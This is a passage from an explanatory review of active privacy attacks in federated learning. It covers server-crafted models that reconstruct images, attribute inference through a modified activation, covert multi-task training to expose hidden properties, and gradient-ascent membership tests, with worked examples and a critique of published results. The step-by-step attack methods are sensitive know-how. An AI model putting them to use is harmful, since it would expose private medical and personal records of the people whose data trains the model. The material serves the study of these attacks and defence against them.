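A client that both sabotages the model and tries to infer other clients' data is a problem for defenders, because the server and the honest clients protect different things. The server tries to keep the model accurate through robust aggregation, which wasn't designed to stop data from leaking. The honest clients add noise to their updates to keep their data private, but noise wasn't designed to deal with hostile updates. Encrypting the updates helps no more here than it does against a passive client.

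### What an active server can do

A client can influence other clients only through the average, so they all receive the same altered model. The server decides what each client receives. Enthoven and Al-Ars note that the server can choose who takes part, send a custom model to one client and tell the clients' updates apart before combining them. Secure aggregation prevents the server from telling the updates apart, but not from doing the other two.

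The server can also isolate a client by leaving other clients' updates out of the model it sends back. Suppose client B has only one record, 10, and the server keeps returning B's own model to B. With one local step per round, B's model moves from 0 to 5, 7.5, 8.75 and 9.375, approaching 10. In normal training it would have settled at 5. Isolation made the membership attack by Nasr and colleagues more accurate.

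Researchers disagree about how realistic such a server is. Yue and colleagues consider a fully compromised server unrealistic in many cases, because operators usually run servers in controlled environments. In *ARES*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that clients depend on the server for the model and cannot see how it works, and that anyone who gained access to the server, even briefly, could carry out the attack.

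### Reconstructing images with a specially prepared model

The attack by Gong and colleagues, also called ARES, shows how much a server can gain by choosing the model's parameters. It relies on the link between gradients and features. In the earlier example, the features (2, 0, 1) and an error of 0.5 gave the gradient row (1, 0, 0.5). Each row belongs to one neuron, which produces one entry in the layer's output. A neuron usually also has a bias, a parameter added to its output, and the gradient for the bias equals the error, 0.5. Dividing the row by this bias gradient gives the exact features, (2, 0, 1).

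This works only if a single record activates the neuron. To separate the records in a batch, the server gives every neuron in the layer the same weights but a different threshold. Suppose two neurons have thresholds of 0 and 2, and two records produce values of 1 and 3. Only the second record activates the neuron with threshold 2, so the server can recover that record's features from that neuron. Both records activate the other neuron, so the server subtracts the second record's contribution to get the first record's features.

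Earlier attacks used the same idea but usually had to insert an extra layer at the start of the network, which clients might notice. ARES changes only the weights and biases. It uses a layer deeper in the network, so it recovers features instead of images and must then find the image that produced them. Many images could produce the same features, so ARES represents images as combinations of wave patterns, much as JPEG compression does, and favours those that fit the features with few patterns.

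Gong and colleagues measured reconstruction quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where higher is better. A PSNR of 19 corresponds to a typical error of about 11% of the brightness range, and a PSNR of 42 to an error below 1%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photos, the best passive attack reached 19 with batches of 32 and 64 images and produced nothing recognisable with batches of 256. ARES reached 105, 91 and 42 with batches of 32, 64 and 256 images, respectively.

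The attack also worked with secure aggregation. The server sent ten clients models with the same architecture but different active parts, so each client's gradients ended up in a different place in the sum. The average PSNR was still above 50 with 32 or 64 images per client.

These results come from small four-layer networks, and the FedAvg tests used batches of only eight images. The attack also replaces weights that the model needs for its task, so a client that tested the model before training it would probably notice a sudden loss of accuracy, except at the start of training, when accuracy is already low.

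### Inferring one missing attribute

In attribute inference, the attacker infers a missing value, such as a person's gender, in a record it otherwise knows. In *Active Attribute Inference Against Well-Generalized Models In Federated Learning*, Gomes, Mendes and Vilela developed such an attack for a server that sees only the sum of the clients' updates.

The server adjusts the weights leading to one neuron so that its input depends on the target record. If the person has the attribute, the input is well above zero. If not, it is slightly below zero, and for everyone else's records it is far below zero. The neuron then multiplies the error passing back through it by

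1 if x > 0, and a · eˣ if x ≤ 0

where x is the neuron's input and a is a negative constant. With a = −1, an input of 2 gives 1, an input of −0.1 gives about −0.9, and an input of −10 gives −0.00005. The sign of the neuron's gradient therefore reveals the attribute. Other people's records add almost nothing, so the server can read the sign even from a sum over many clients.

Gomes and colleagues chose models that were about as accurate on new data as on their training data. Such models are usually harder to attack passively. The model trained on celebrity photos was 79% accurate, and the one trained on app permission requests was 77% accurate. For the celebrity photos, the AUC on training records, restricted to false-positive rates up to 25%, was close to or above 0.8 for every attribute and exceeded 0.9 for some. The attack did no better than guessing on records outside the training data,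 so its success came from what the clients' training revealed.

The results for permission requests were much weaker. The AUC exceeded 0.7 for only a few attributes, and for all but one of them the attack did no better on training records than on other records. Most of its success on permission requests is therefore weak evidence of leaks from the training data.

The attack also requires an unusual network, in which the neuron uses a standard function called ELU but with a negative constant a. The constant is normally positive, which would give the gradient the same sign whether or not the person had the attribute. A server that designs the model could make the constant negative, but a client could see this by inspecting the architecture. The damage to accuracy is easier to hide, because the celebrity-photo models recovered completely after a few more rounds of normal training.

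### When active interference adds little

An active server doesn't always learn much more than a passive one. Diana and colleagues studied regression, in which a model predicts a number such as income instead of a category. They first tested an existing attack that looks for the attribute values whose gradient points in nearly the same direction as the client's update. With four clients and US census data, the passive version inferred people's gender with 71% accuracy when the shared model was trained for classification. When the model was trained for regression and the client had more than 256 records, accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. An active version, in which the server kept returning the client's own model, improved the regression results only slightly.

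The explanation seems to be that the attack used the wrong evidence. An update says less about each record as a client's dataset grows. Diana and colleagues instead tried both possible values of the attribute in each record and chose the one that gave the model a lower loss. For a linear model, they proved that the accuracy of this method is at least

1 − 4E/θ²

where E is the model's mean squared error on the client's data and θ is the weight of the attribute. The method can get a record wrong only if the model's error on it is at least half of θ, and a low average error leaves room for few such records. If gender shifts the predicted income by 10 (in thousands of dollars) and E is 5, accuracy is at least 80%. If E is 25 or more, the formula guarantees nothing.

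The server therefore benefits from a model that fits the client's own data as closely as possible, and isolating the client produces such a model. In the new attack, the server also adjusts the client's model before returning it, so that the model fits the data faster and the client doesn't get back exactly what it sent. The table compares the two methods after normal training, with 50 additional rounds for the active versions.

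| Data and attribute | Existing attack, passive | Existing attack, active | New attack, passive | New attack, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes in Louisiana, gender | 60.4% | 60.2% | 75.3% | 94.3% |
| Incomes across the US, gender | 55.0% | 53.4% | 55.8% | 78.1% |
| Medical charges, smoking | 87.3% | 87.3% | 95.9% | 96.8% |

Active interference barely helped the existing method, but it raised the new method's accuracy by 19 and 22 percentage points on the two income datasets. It could add little on the medical charges dataset, where accuracy was already high. Both methods did better against clients with fewer records, because a model can fit a small dataset more closely.

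Apart from the one attribute, the attacker in these tests knew everything about each person, including the income or medical bill that the model was meant to predict. The new method's advantage may also be limited to regression, since Diana and colleagues found that the gradient-based attack did better in preliminary tests on classification.

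## Training the shared model to separate data by a hidden property

Tampering helped the attack by Diana and colleagues because that attack depended on a model that closely fitted a single client's records. To find out whether another client's photos show people with glasses, an attacker instead needs a shared model whose internal features differ between photos with glasses and photos without.

A passive client relies on the model developing such features by itself. Melis and colleagues proposed an active attack in which the client trains the model to develop them. The attack uses multi-task learning, a standard way to train one network for several tasks at once, but the other clients don't know about the second task.

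### A second output that only the attacker has

A network that classifies photos by gender is a stack of layers with an output on top. The attacker adds a second output on top of the same layers in its own copy. In an example from De Cristofaro's *Membership and Property Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning*, the original, public output predicts gender and the attacker's private one predicts whose face is in the photo.

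Each record the attacker trains on needs one label for the main task and another for the property. The attacker then minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L = α · L(main) + (1 − α) · L(property)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. A round would run as follows for the attacker.

1. It receives the global model and attaches its private output.
2. It computes the gradient of the joint loss on its own records. It uses one part of this gradient to improve the private output and uploads the rest, which covers only the parameters that every client has.
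3. On the side, it collects example gradients for a property classifier, as a passive attacker does. For these it uses the main loss alone, because the victim has no private output.
4. It runs the property classifier on the other clients' share of the change in the global model.

The private output takes a photo as input and is used only to train the shared layers. To learn about other clients' data, the attacker uses the separate property classifier, which takes a gradient as input.

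### How the private output changes the shared layers

The private output never leaves the attacker's computer, but it affects what the attacker uploads. A layer's gradient depends on the error it receives from above, and a shared layer below two outputs receives errors from both:

∂L/∂W = [α · δ(main) + (1 − α) · δ(property)] · hᵀ

Here W is the layer's weights, h is its input features, and each δ is the error that one of the two losses passes back to the layer. The attacker adds the second term.

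For example, suppose the shared layers of a very small network produce two features. The first measures cues to a person's gender. The second is w · c, where w is a shared weight and c is 1 for a photo with glasses and 0 for a photo without. The gender output is the first feature plus u times the second. Both w and u start at 0, so the second feature is 0 for every photo and the network ignores glasses.

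Training by honest clients doesn't change w while u is 0, because w can't affect the gender output. The attacker's private output is the second feature, with a loss of ½(w · c − p)², where p is 1 for glasses and 0 otherwise. On a photo with glasses, the gradient of this loss with respect to w is w − 1, which is −1 at the start. With α = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.5, one step raises the attacker's copy of w to 0.25. If there is one other client of equal weight, the new global model has w = 0.125.

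Each further round moves w an eighth of the remaining distance to 1, so w passes 0.9 after 18 rounds. With 12 equal clients, this takes 110 rounds. The attacker's smaller share of the average slows the attack but doesn't stop it, provided the attacker takes part in every round.

Nothing in this example works against the attacker. In a real network, both tasks use many of the same weights, so the honest clients' training could undo part of the attacker's change each round. A phone that takes part in only one or two of thousands of rounds has little chance of having a lasting effect on the model.

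### From separable features to separable gradients

In the example, the victim trains only on gender, but its gradients reveal glasses through the weight u. The gradient for u on a photo is the gender error multiplied by the second feature. Before the attack, that feature was always 0, so the gradient for u was 0 for every photo. Once w has reached 0.9, a photo with glasses and a gender error of −0.4 gives a gradient of −0.36, while a photo without glasses still gives 0.

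Melis and colleagues write that once the model has separable representations, meaning internal values that fall into distinct groups for data with and without the property, the gradients will be separable too, but the example shows that this doesn't follow automatically. Suppose the correct gender output is 1 for women and 0 for men. When the model is unsure, its errors will tend to be negative on women and positive on men. If a batch contains one woman and one man, both with glasses, and their errors are −0.4 and +0.4, the entries for u are −0.36 and +0.36. These cancel out, so this part of the gradient doesn't reveal the glasses even though the feature separates the photos perfectly. The entry also shrinks towards 0 when the model already predicts everyone's gender correctly.

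An attacker looking for one particular person has an easier task, because all photos of that person have the same gender label and their errors usually have the same sign. Real networks also have far more entries where a property can show up. In the two-party passive tests on gender classifiers, Melis and colleagues got an AUC of 0.94 for eyeglasses and 1.0 for sunglasses, so the cancellation was far from complete.

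Some broader evidence for the link between features and gradients comes from passive attacks. *Transfer Learning in Property Inference Attacks* (Knabenhans, 2021), a student project, repeated the passive attack with two clients on about 13,000 face photos, covering five main tasks, 44 properties and two network designs. It also measured how well a network trained for one task could serve as the starting point for another, which indicates how much its features already reveal about the second task. This measure predicted well how much the gradients leaked, particularly when the two tasks were unrelated.

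The same project's passive attack results give an idea of how much an active attacker could gain by tampering. When the shared model learned to recognise smiles, the passive attack scored the equivalent of an AUC of about 0.95 on high cheekbones but less than 0.55 on whether a person was chubby. When the model learned to recognise Black people, scores on properties almost uncorrelated with that task ranged from the equivalent of about 0.58 to 0.95. In these tests, either every photo in a batch had the property or none did, which is the easiest version of the task. Tampering can add little at the top of this range. It could add more at the bottom, where the model's own features give a passive attacker almost no information about the property.

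### What better separation is worth

A simple model of the attacker's scores shows how much an active attack could gain. Suppose the scores for batches without the property follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the scores for batches with it follow the same curve moved up by d standard deviations. The difference between two random scores, one from each group, has a standard deviation √2 times as large as either score alone. The probability that the score from the batch with the property is higher is therefore

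AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the same function as in FedMIA. A separation of one standard deviation gives an AUC of 0.76, and two give 0.92.

If only half of the photos in a batch have the property, the batch's average moves half as far, so d is halved. Adding more clients doesn't change how far the victim shifts the total, but it adds noise. With 11 other clients whose gradients are equally noisy, the noise is √11, or about 3.3, times as large.

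| Separation (full batch, two participants) | AUC | AUC if half the batch has the property | AUC if the victim is one of 11 other clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

Melis and colleagues measured similar values to the bottom row with passive attacks on face photos, getting an AUC of 1.0 with two participants and around 0.8 with 12. The match is only rough, because real scores may not follow bell curves and a separation well above 4 would also give an AUC that rounds to 1.0.

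AUC also understates the gain for an attacker looking for something rare. Suppose a person appears in one batch out of 2,500, and the attacker sets its threshold to flag 1% of the other batches, which produces about 25 false alarms. The attacker's chance of flagging the right batch is 9% with a separation of 1, 37% with a separation of 2, and 95% with a separation of 4. Even with a separation of 4, the right batch is only one of about 26 that the attacker flags.

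If the property appears in many rounds, a passive attacker can average scores across them instead of tampering with training. Averaging four similar rounds halves the noise, provided the noise is independent between rounds, which helps as much as doubling the separation in a single round. For a trait present in the victim's data throughout training, this may work about as well as tampering, with no risk of being detected. Tampering makes more sense when the property appears only briefly, or when the model doesn't represent it at all, since averaging can't help if the separation is zero.

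### The experiment with one person's photos

Melis and colleagues tested the active attack on FaceScrub, a collection of small photos of actors' faces. They used 18,809 photos of the 100 people with the most pictures. The shared model had three convolutional layers, which detect patterns in small areas of an image, followed by a layer of 256 features and an output for gender. The two participants were the attacker and the victim.

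The attacker wanted to know whether photos of one person, whom the paper calls ID 4, were in the victim's training data. Photos of this person appeared in only one batch and made up half of it, which is 16 photos at the usual batch size of 32.

ID 4 was not among the three people whom the passive attack detected well in half a batch, and was one of the two it missed under FedAvg. That made ID 4 a sensible choice for testing whether tampering can create features that the model lacks. However, the active test used the easier two-party setting, so it doesn't show whether tampering would have made the attack succeed under FedAvg.

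The researchers repeated the attack with several values of α, and the AUC rose as α increased. In the introduction, they report an AUC of 0.9 for detecting a person whose data makes up half of a single batch in this dataset, but they don't say whether that figure comes from the active attack or give a value of α for it.

The paper uses α inconsistently. In the printed formula, α is the weight on the main task, so a passive attacker would have α = 1, and a higher α would weaken the attack. At α = 0, the attacker would ignore gender altogether. But the description of the experiment treats α = 0 as the passive case and reports that the attack improves as α rises. De Cristofaro's slides repeat the printed formula, so they don't resolve the contradiction. Most likely, α was the weight on the property in the experiment. If so, the highest value discussed in the text, 0.7, means that the attacker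 gave 70% of the weight to recognising ID 4 and 30% to gender.

The AUC may also be noisy. Read literally, the paper's description puts the person in only one batch, which gives the attacker a single positive example per training run. The AUC for that run is then the share of the other batches that scored lower, so one unusually clear or blurry set of 16 photos could change it substantially. Averaging over many runs would fix this, but the paper gives no number of repetitions for this test, which covers only one person. An improvement is plausible, but its size is much less certain.

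### Evidence that the features separated

To show why the attack improved, Melis and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the values in the model's final fully connected layer for α = 0 and α = 0.7. This method places points with many coordinates on a flat page so that near neighbours stay close together. The photos of ID 4 formed a tighter group at α = 0.7, which the researchers take as evidence that the model had learned to separate them better from other photos.

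The t-SNE plot is weaker evidence than it looks, because t-SNE adjusts to how densely the points lie in each area. A group that looks tight in the plot may not be tight in the original layer. The arrangement can also change with the method's settings and its random starting point. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier on the layer's values and compare how well it recognises ID 4 in new photos at each value of α.

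The plot's caption gives the gender and identity of each point but not the owner of the photo. Ownership matters because only separation on the victim's photos would help the attack. The attacker trains the shared layers on its own pictures of ID 4, and a network can learn to pick out those particular pictures without learning to recognise the person.

Melis and colleagues cite the same figure as an example of gradients becoming separable, but the plots show features. Their only evidence about gradients is indirect. The property classifier works on gradients, and its AUC rose. A higher AUC is what an attacker wants, but it doesn't show which link in the explanation was responsible. The AUC could in principle have risen for another reason. For example, if the attacker's uploads slowed the learning of gender, the victim's gender errors would stay larger, and since errors multiply features in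 the gradient, every feature would become easier to detect.

### The photos an attacker needs

Melis and colleagues list one extra requirement for the active attack: the auxiliary data must have labels for the main task as well as for the property. In practice this adds little, because a passive attacker also needs the main label to compute a gradient on a photo. Knabenhans lists both labels as a requirement of the passive attack.

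The amount and variety of data are likely to be bigger obstacles. A passive attacker needs enough photos to train a small classifier on gradients. An active attacker must also train a network with many parameters to recognise a person in new photos, while other clients' updates keep changing that network. If the attacker has only a handful of near-identical photos, the network might learn to recognise those photos rather than the person.

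Photos *without* the property can also be a problem. If the property is the presence of a certain person, photos of anybody else count as examples without it, and no attacker can collect a representative sample of everybody else. *Manipulating Transfer Learning* (2023) describes this problem for a closely related attack. The problem hardly arose in the FaceScrub experiment, because both participants' photos came from the same set of 100 people.

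### Larger federations and later tests

In Melis and colleagues' tests with 4 to 30 participants, all the attacks were passive. Adding participants should weaken the active attack by reducing the attacker's share of the global model and by mixing the victim's gradient with more gradients from other clients. In the simple model of scores, an attacker facing 11 other clients would need about 3.3 times the separation to match its AUC against one, so an attack that only doubled the separation would still have a lower AUC.

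Later work hasn't settled the matter. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, repeated the property attack with 5 to 30 participants over 300 rounds. The shared model classified faces by gender, the attacker tried to infer race, and each client made ten passes over its data per round. With ten participants and no defence, the attack scored 87%. That is surprisingly high for FedAvg, although only the attacker and the victim had any photos with the property. Naseri and colleagues describe both passive and active versions of the attack, but they don't report separate results for the two, as they do for membership inference, so the 87% can't be taken as evidence for the active version.

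Surveys have nevertheless treated the active attack's advantage as established. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls it "simple yet more effective" than the passive one. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023) mentions a newer active attack for ordinary federations, by Xu and Li, which instead reconstructs gradients for the target attribute using CycleGAN, a network that converts one kind of image into another. Its results would therefore be weak evidence about multi-task training.

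The closest test of the same idea comes from transfer learning, in which a developer continues training someone else's model on private data. In *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference* (2023), the attacker supplies the original model, trained so that its internal values follow different distributions for records with and without a chosen property, such as the presence of a certain person. The attacker then examines the developer's finished model to infer whether the private data included records with that property. The attack reached AUCs above 0.9.

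The transfer-learning attack supports the central claim that someone can prepare a model to reveal a property of data it is later trained on, but it doesn't show that one client among several can do this. In transfer learning, the attacker trains the whole model before the victim uses it, while a client in a federation has to compete with everyone else's updates in every round. The transfer-learning attacker also studies a finished model rather than a gradient from a single round.

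### The cost to the main task

If tampering made the gender classifier noticeably worse, the other participants might investigate or abandon the project. Melis and colleagues conclude that an active attacker can add features of its choosing "without a significant impact" on the main task, but they do not report the gender classifier's accuracy under the active attack.

A rough calculation suggests that the attack would directly slow training on the main task only modestly. Suppose two participants have similar data and equal weight, and the attacker gives gender only 30% of the weight in its own loss. The combined push towards a better gender classifier is then (1 + 0.3)/2, or 65% of what it would be with two honest participants. With 12 participants, it is about 94%. The model could still reach the same accuracy with more rounds if the features for the property don't interfere with those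 for gender. They didn't in the two-feature example, where each task had its own feature, but they could in a small network that needs all of its capacity for the main task.

Measurements from the transfer-learning attack suggest a trade-off between inferring the property and preserving the model's accuracy. The main paper reports no significant loss of performance on the main task, but its supplement compares two ways of manipulating the model. One had a negligible effect on accuracy in every setting. The other was usually the more effective attack, but it noticeably affected accuracy in some settings, including one where the original model recognised faces. The researchers used the stronger method where it did little harm and the weaker one elsewhere. A client in a federation could make a similar choice by adjusting α, since it receives the global model every round and can check the model's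 performance.

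## Raising the loss on a chosen record to test membership

A client can test whether anyone else trained on a particular record by making the shared model worse at that record and seeing whether it stays worse. For example, a hospital that had obtained a copy of a patient's record could find out whether another hospital in the federation trained on it. Nasr and colleagues, who proposed the method, call it a gradient ascent attack.

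Ordinary training subtracts the gradient from the parameters, which lowers the loss. The attacker adds it instead:

W ← W + γ · ∂L/∂W

Here W is the attacker's copy of the parameters, L is the loss on the target record, and γ is the step size.

1. The attacker receives the global model and computes the gradient of the loss on the target record.
2. It moves its own copy of the parameters a step in the direction that raises this loss, and uploads the result.
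3. The server averages the uploads, so the next global model has a higher loss on the record than it would otherwise have had.
4. The other clients train that model as usual. If one of them has the record, its training lowers the loss on it again.
5. The attacker measures the loss and gradient on the following global model, then repeats the attack.

The victim's reaction therefore appears one round after the attacker's step. The attacker can target many records in the same upload. To decide whether each record was in the training data, it feeds its measurements into the same kind of neural network as in the passive attack, so it still needs some known members to train that network. Bai and colleagues point out in their survey that such records may be hard to get where privacy rules are strict, as in medicine.

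*Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) describes what happens after the attacker raises the loss on the record. If some client has the record, its training sharply reduces the loss. Otherwise the loss stays almost unchanged, because no client's training data specifically affects the loss on that record.

### An example with four clients

Suppose four clients with equal weight train a simple linear model, and the model's error on the target record is 1 at the start. In each round, the attacker's step raises the error by 40% in its own copy of the model. If another client has the record, its training removes 80% of the error in its copy. The remaining clients' training doesn't affect the record. In a linear model, averaging the parameters also averages the errors, so each round multiplies the error by

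(1.4 + 0.2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.9 if one client has the record, and

(1.4 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.1 if none does.

If the attacker trains honestly on unrelated data instead, the 1.4 becomes 1 and the two factors are 0.8 and 1.

| Rounds | Non-member, with attack | Member, with attack | Non-member, no attack | Member, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.33 |
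| 10 | 2.59 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.11 |

After one round, the gap between member and non-member is 0.2 with or without the attack, so a single push doesn't help the attacker. Repeating the push helps because it keeps the member's error large enough for the victim's training to keep making visible corrections. Without the attack, the error soon becomes so small that there is little left to correct. After ten rounds, the gap is about 2.2 with the attack and 0.9 without it.

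However, the attack doesn't increase the ratio between the two errors. After ten rounds, the non-member's error is 7.4 times the member's with the attack and 9.3 times without it.

The absolute gap matters when random disturbances have a fixed size. If training on other records randomly shifts the error with a standard deviation of 0.5, a gap of 0.9 is less than two standard deviations, while a gap of 2.2 is more than four. By widening the gap, the attack then makes the membership test much more reliable.

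The ratio of a record's error to its starting value matters when some records are much easier than others. Suppose a non-member's error starts at 0.1 and a member's starts at 1. After ten rounds of the attack, the errors are 0.26 and 0.35, so an attacker who compares only these errors gets both records wrong. Without the attack, the errors would be 0.10 and 0.11, also in the wrong order. The attacker can avoid this mistake by comparing each error with its starting value. This requires no tampering because the attacker has saved every global model.

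The example also assumes that nobody else's data resembles the target. Suppose no client has the record, but two have similar ones, and training on these removes 40% of the error on the target in each of the two clients' copies of the model. The factor is then (1.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 1)/4 = 0.9, the same as for a member. To avoid this false alarm, the attacker has to compare the target with similar records that it knows nobody used.

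Choosing the step size γ is another difficulty. The attack differs little from honest training if γ is very small, and the victim's training can't fully offset the increase in error if γ is large. For example, if the attacker's step triples the error in its own copy, the error grows each round by a factor of 1.3 for a member and 1.5 for a non-member, reaching about 14 and 58 after ten rounds. In a neural network, damage on that scale would probably affect other records too.

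### The effect on members and non-members

Nasr and colleagues observed a similar pattern in a real network. They trained a model on shopping records while the server carried out the attack, and plotted the size of the gradient in the last layer. Attacked members had gradients close in size to those of members the server left alone, because the clients' training cancelled out the server's push. The gradients of attacked non-members kept growing.

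Most of the extra separation therefore came from the non-members. The same is true in the example, where ten rounds of the attack add 1.59 to the non-member's error but only 0.24 to the member's. So if no other client has the target record, the model ends up clearly wrong on it and probably also worse on similar records.

### Passive and active attacks compared

The main comparison used four participants. An attacking client tried to find out whether any of the other three had a given record, while an attacking server targeted each client separately. The server could also isolate a client from the others' updates. AlexNet and DenseNet are image-recognition network designs. Texas100 contains hospital discharge records, and Purchase100 contains shopping records. The figures are the attack's accuracy.

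| Attacker | CIFAR-100, AlexNet | CIFAR-100, DenseNet | Texas100 | Purchase100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client, passive | 73.1% | 72.2% | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Client, gradient ascent | 76.3% | 76.7% | 66.4% | 69.8% |
| Server, passive | 85.1% | 79.2% | 66.4% | 72.4% |
| Server, gradient ascent | 88.2% | 82.1% | 69.5% | 75.4% |
| Server, isolating a client | 89.0% | 84.3% | 69.3% | 75.3% |
| Server, both | 92.1% | 87.3% | 71.7% | 82.5% |

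Gradient ascent raised a client's accuracy at inferring membership by 3.2 to 4.5 percentage points and the server's by about 3. A client using it never did better than a server that only observed, though it matched that server on the hospital records. Receiving each client's model separately generally helped an attacker more than tampering did.

Isolation helped the server about as much as gradient ascent did on the hospital and shopping records, and rather more on images. On three of the four models, using both gained close to the sum of the separate gains. On the shopping records, using both gained 10.1 points, much more than the sum of 5.9.

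In the four-client example, the two methods work well together because isolating the victim stops the other clients from diluting its reaction. Suppose the server raises the error by 40% and sends the model only to the victim. If the victim has the record, its training multiplies the raised error by 0.2, so the error changes by a factor of 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.28 in one round. If the victim doesn't have the record, the factor is 1.4. With averaging, the factors were 0.9 and 1.1.

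A dishonest server can do even better by designing the model around the target record. *Perfectly Accurate Membership Inference by a Dishonest Central Server in Federated Learning* (2022) presents an attack of this kind that needs only one round. According to Bai and colleagues, the server inserts a small module whose parameters change during training only if the client has the record. A client can't do this, because it doesn't choose the network that the others train.

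### How reliable is the client's gain?

Nasr and colleagues tested the gradient ascent attack on 100 members and 100 non-members. With 200 records, the standard error of an accuracy around 76% is about three points, nearly as large as the gains over the passive attacks. The published figures probably average several tests, since 76.3% of 200 would be 152.6 correct answers, but Nasr and colleagues don't say how many tests they ran or how much the results varied. Every active attack in the table beat its passive counterpart, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, but the size of any one gain is much less certain.

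The AlexNet gain also depends on which of the paper's two passive figures for four participants is correct. The comparison above uses 73.1%. If the other figure, 76.7%, is correct, the attack would have gained nothing, since gradient ascent reached only 76.3%. The 76.7% may be an error, because it is also the active client's result on DenseNet.

Naseri and colleagues reran the original code with four participants and AlexNet, and found an accuracy of about 73% for a passive client, which supports the lower passive figure. They also report 75% for what appears to be an active client, which would be a gain of only about two points. A server that combined isolation with gradient ascent reached about 91%, close to the original 92.1%.

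The image models were also easy targets. Nasr and colleagues don't report the federated models' accuracy, but a centrally trained AlexNet in the same paper classified 99% of its training images correctly and only 44% of new ones. An attacker who answered "member" whenever this model classified an image correctly, and "non-member" otherwise, would be right for 99% of members and 56% of non-members. That is an accuracy of 77.5%, which is higher than either client result for AlexNet in the table.

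The same rule would be only 59% accurate on the centrally trained DenseNet, which correctly classified 100% of its training images and 82% of new ones. The more elaborate attack therefore seems to use additional evidence there. According to Zhao and colleagues, a later attack based on the model's predicted probabilities did better than the one by Nasr and colleagues on both image networks, but worse on shopping records.

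The overlap between participants' CIFAR-100 images may also have made those tests easier. If each participant independently drew its 30,000 images from the 50,000 training images, about 69% of the images the other three held would have belonged to at least two of them. Every participant that holds an image corrects the error, so two holders in the four-client example would reduce the factor from 0.9 to 0.7. An attacker looking for a patient's record that only one hospital has would get a weaker signal. But overlap can't explain the whole benefit of gradient ascent, because a client also gained 4.0 points on both the hospital and the shopping records, where participants had separate data.

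Nasr and colleagues reported only accuracy for the federated attacks, and this is the most serious gap for anyone judging the practical risk. If one in 100 candidates were a member and the attack misclassified members and non-members at the same rate, about 3% of the records it flagged would be members, whether its accuracy was the active client's 76.3% or the passive client's 73.1%. Gradient ascent might still be more useful than this suggests, because it raises the loss on non-members that the model fits well, which are a likely source of false alarms. Showing this would require the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

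### Larger gains against a simpler passive attack

In *Find a Scapegoat*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent as a baseline for a newer attack. One of ten clients was hostile, 80% of the clients took part in each round, and the attacker had 300 target records. Both the passive and the active version classed a record as a member if the global model classified it correctly.

| Dataset | Passive client | Client using gradient ascent |
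|---|---|---|
| Texas100 (hospital records) | 64.3% | 82.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (photos of objects) | 58.0% | 72.7% |
| STL10 (photos of objects) | 61.7% | 80.7% |
| FER2013 (facial expressions) | 63.0% | 82.3% |

These gains of 15 to 19 points are several times as large as the original ones. One likely reason is that the simple rule leaves more room for improvement. It fails on non-members that the model classifies correctly, and gradient ascent can push the model into misclassifying them. In the four-client example, suppose the model misclassifies a record once its error exceeds 1.5. After ten rounds without the attack, the error is 1 for the non-member and 0.11 for the member, so the model classifies both correctly and the rule can't tell them apart. With the attack, the errors are 2.59 and 0.35, and only the member is still classified correctly. The rule depends on the absolute size of the error,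 which the attack changes most.

Mo and colleagues also took each attack's accuracy from its best round, and a real attacker wouldn't know which round that was. Choosing the best round inflates every score. With 300 targets and several hundred independent rounds, random guessing would reach 58% or 59% in its best round. Successive global models are similar, so the real inflation should be smaller, but the passive score of 58.0% on CIFAR-10 is still very weak evidence of a leak. The active scores are too high for this inflation to explain.

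The gain was less dependable when clients had different mixes of classes. Gradient ascent raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 57.0% to 61.0%, although it still added 17 points on Texas100. Accuracy also fell as the federation grew from 8 to 30 clients with one attacker, and as the number of target records rose from 100 to 500.

### Attempts on other models

In *Membership Information Leakage in Federated Contrastive Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied gradient ascent to models that learn from unlabelled images. Clients train such a model to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image. In one version of the attack, the attacker raises the loss only on its own copy of the trained model, and the loss rises more slowly for members. This version is passive because the attacker uploads nothing. The researchers report that it reached an accuracy above 80% with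 the best threshold.

For the version with uploads, they plotted how the loss changed but gave no comparable accuracy figure. They had also trained the starting model for 500 rounds to make it overfit sooner, which favours the attacker. The size and number of the ascent steps had to match how much the model overfit. An outsider could only estimate the overfitting, but a client can gauge it by comparing the loss on its own records with the loss on new ones.

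The least favourable results come from *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022), which tested the server's attack using AUC as well as accuracy. Only code for centrally trained models was public, so the researchers wrote the federated version themselves. They copied the original setup of four clients and 300 rounds but used different datasets.

| Dataset | AUC, isolating a client | AUC, isolation and gradient ascent | Model's accuracy, isolation | Model's accuracy, isolation and gradient ascent |
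|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.502 | 0.502 | 99.0% | 10.0% |
| Photos of clothing | 0.546 | 0.516 | 91.0% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.551 | 0.528 | 86.2% | 86.2% |

Even the server, with access to every client's model, did little better than guessing, and gradient ascent never helped. The researchers suspect that gradient ascent is hard to calibrate. They attribute the fall in the model's accuracy mainly to targets that were also in its test set. But a model with ten equally common classes gets 10% right by always giving the same answer, so the attack had probably ruined the model, as too large a step would, leaving little information in it about which clients trained on which records.

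Calibration can't explain the weak results for isolation alone. These models were better at classifying new images than the AlexNet that Nasr and colleagues attacked, and the one for CIFAR-10 started from a network pretrained on a much larger collection of photos. They probably memorised individual training images less, which would weaken any membership attack.

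## Using mislabelled training data to expose other clients' data

A client can also raise the model's loss on a record by training normally on a mislabelled copy of it, rather than by altering its update. The effect resembles gradient ascent but is easier to control.

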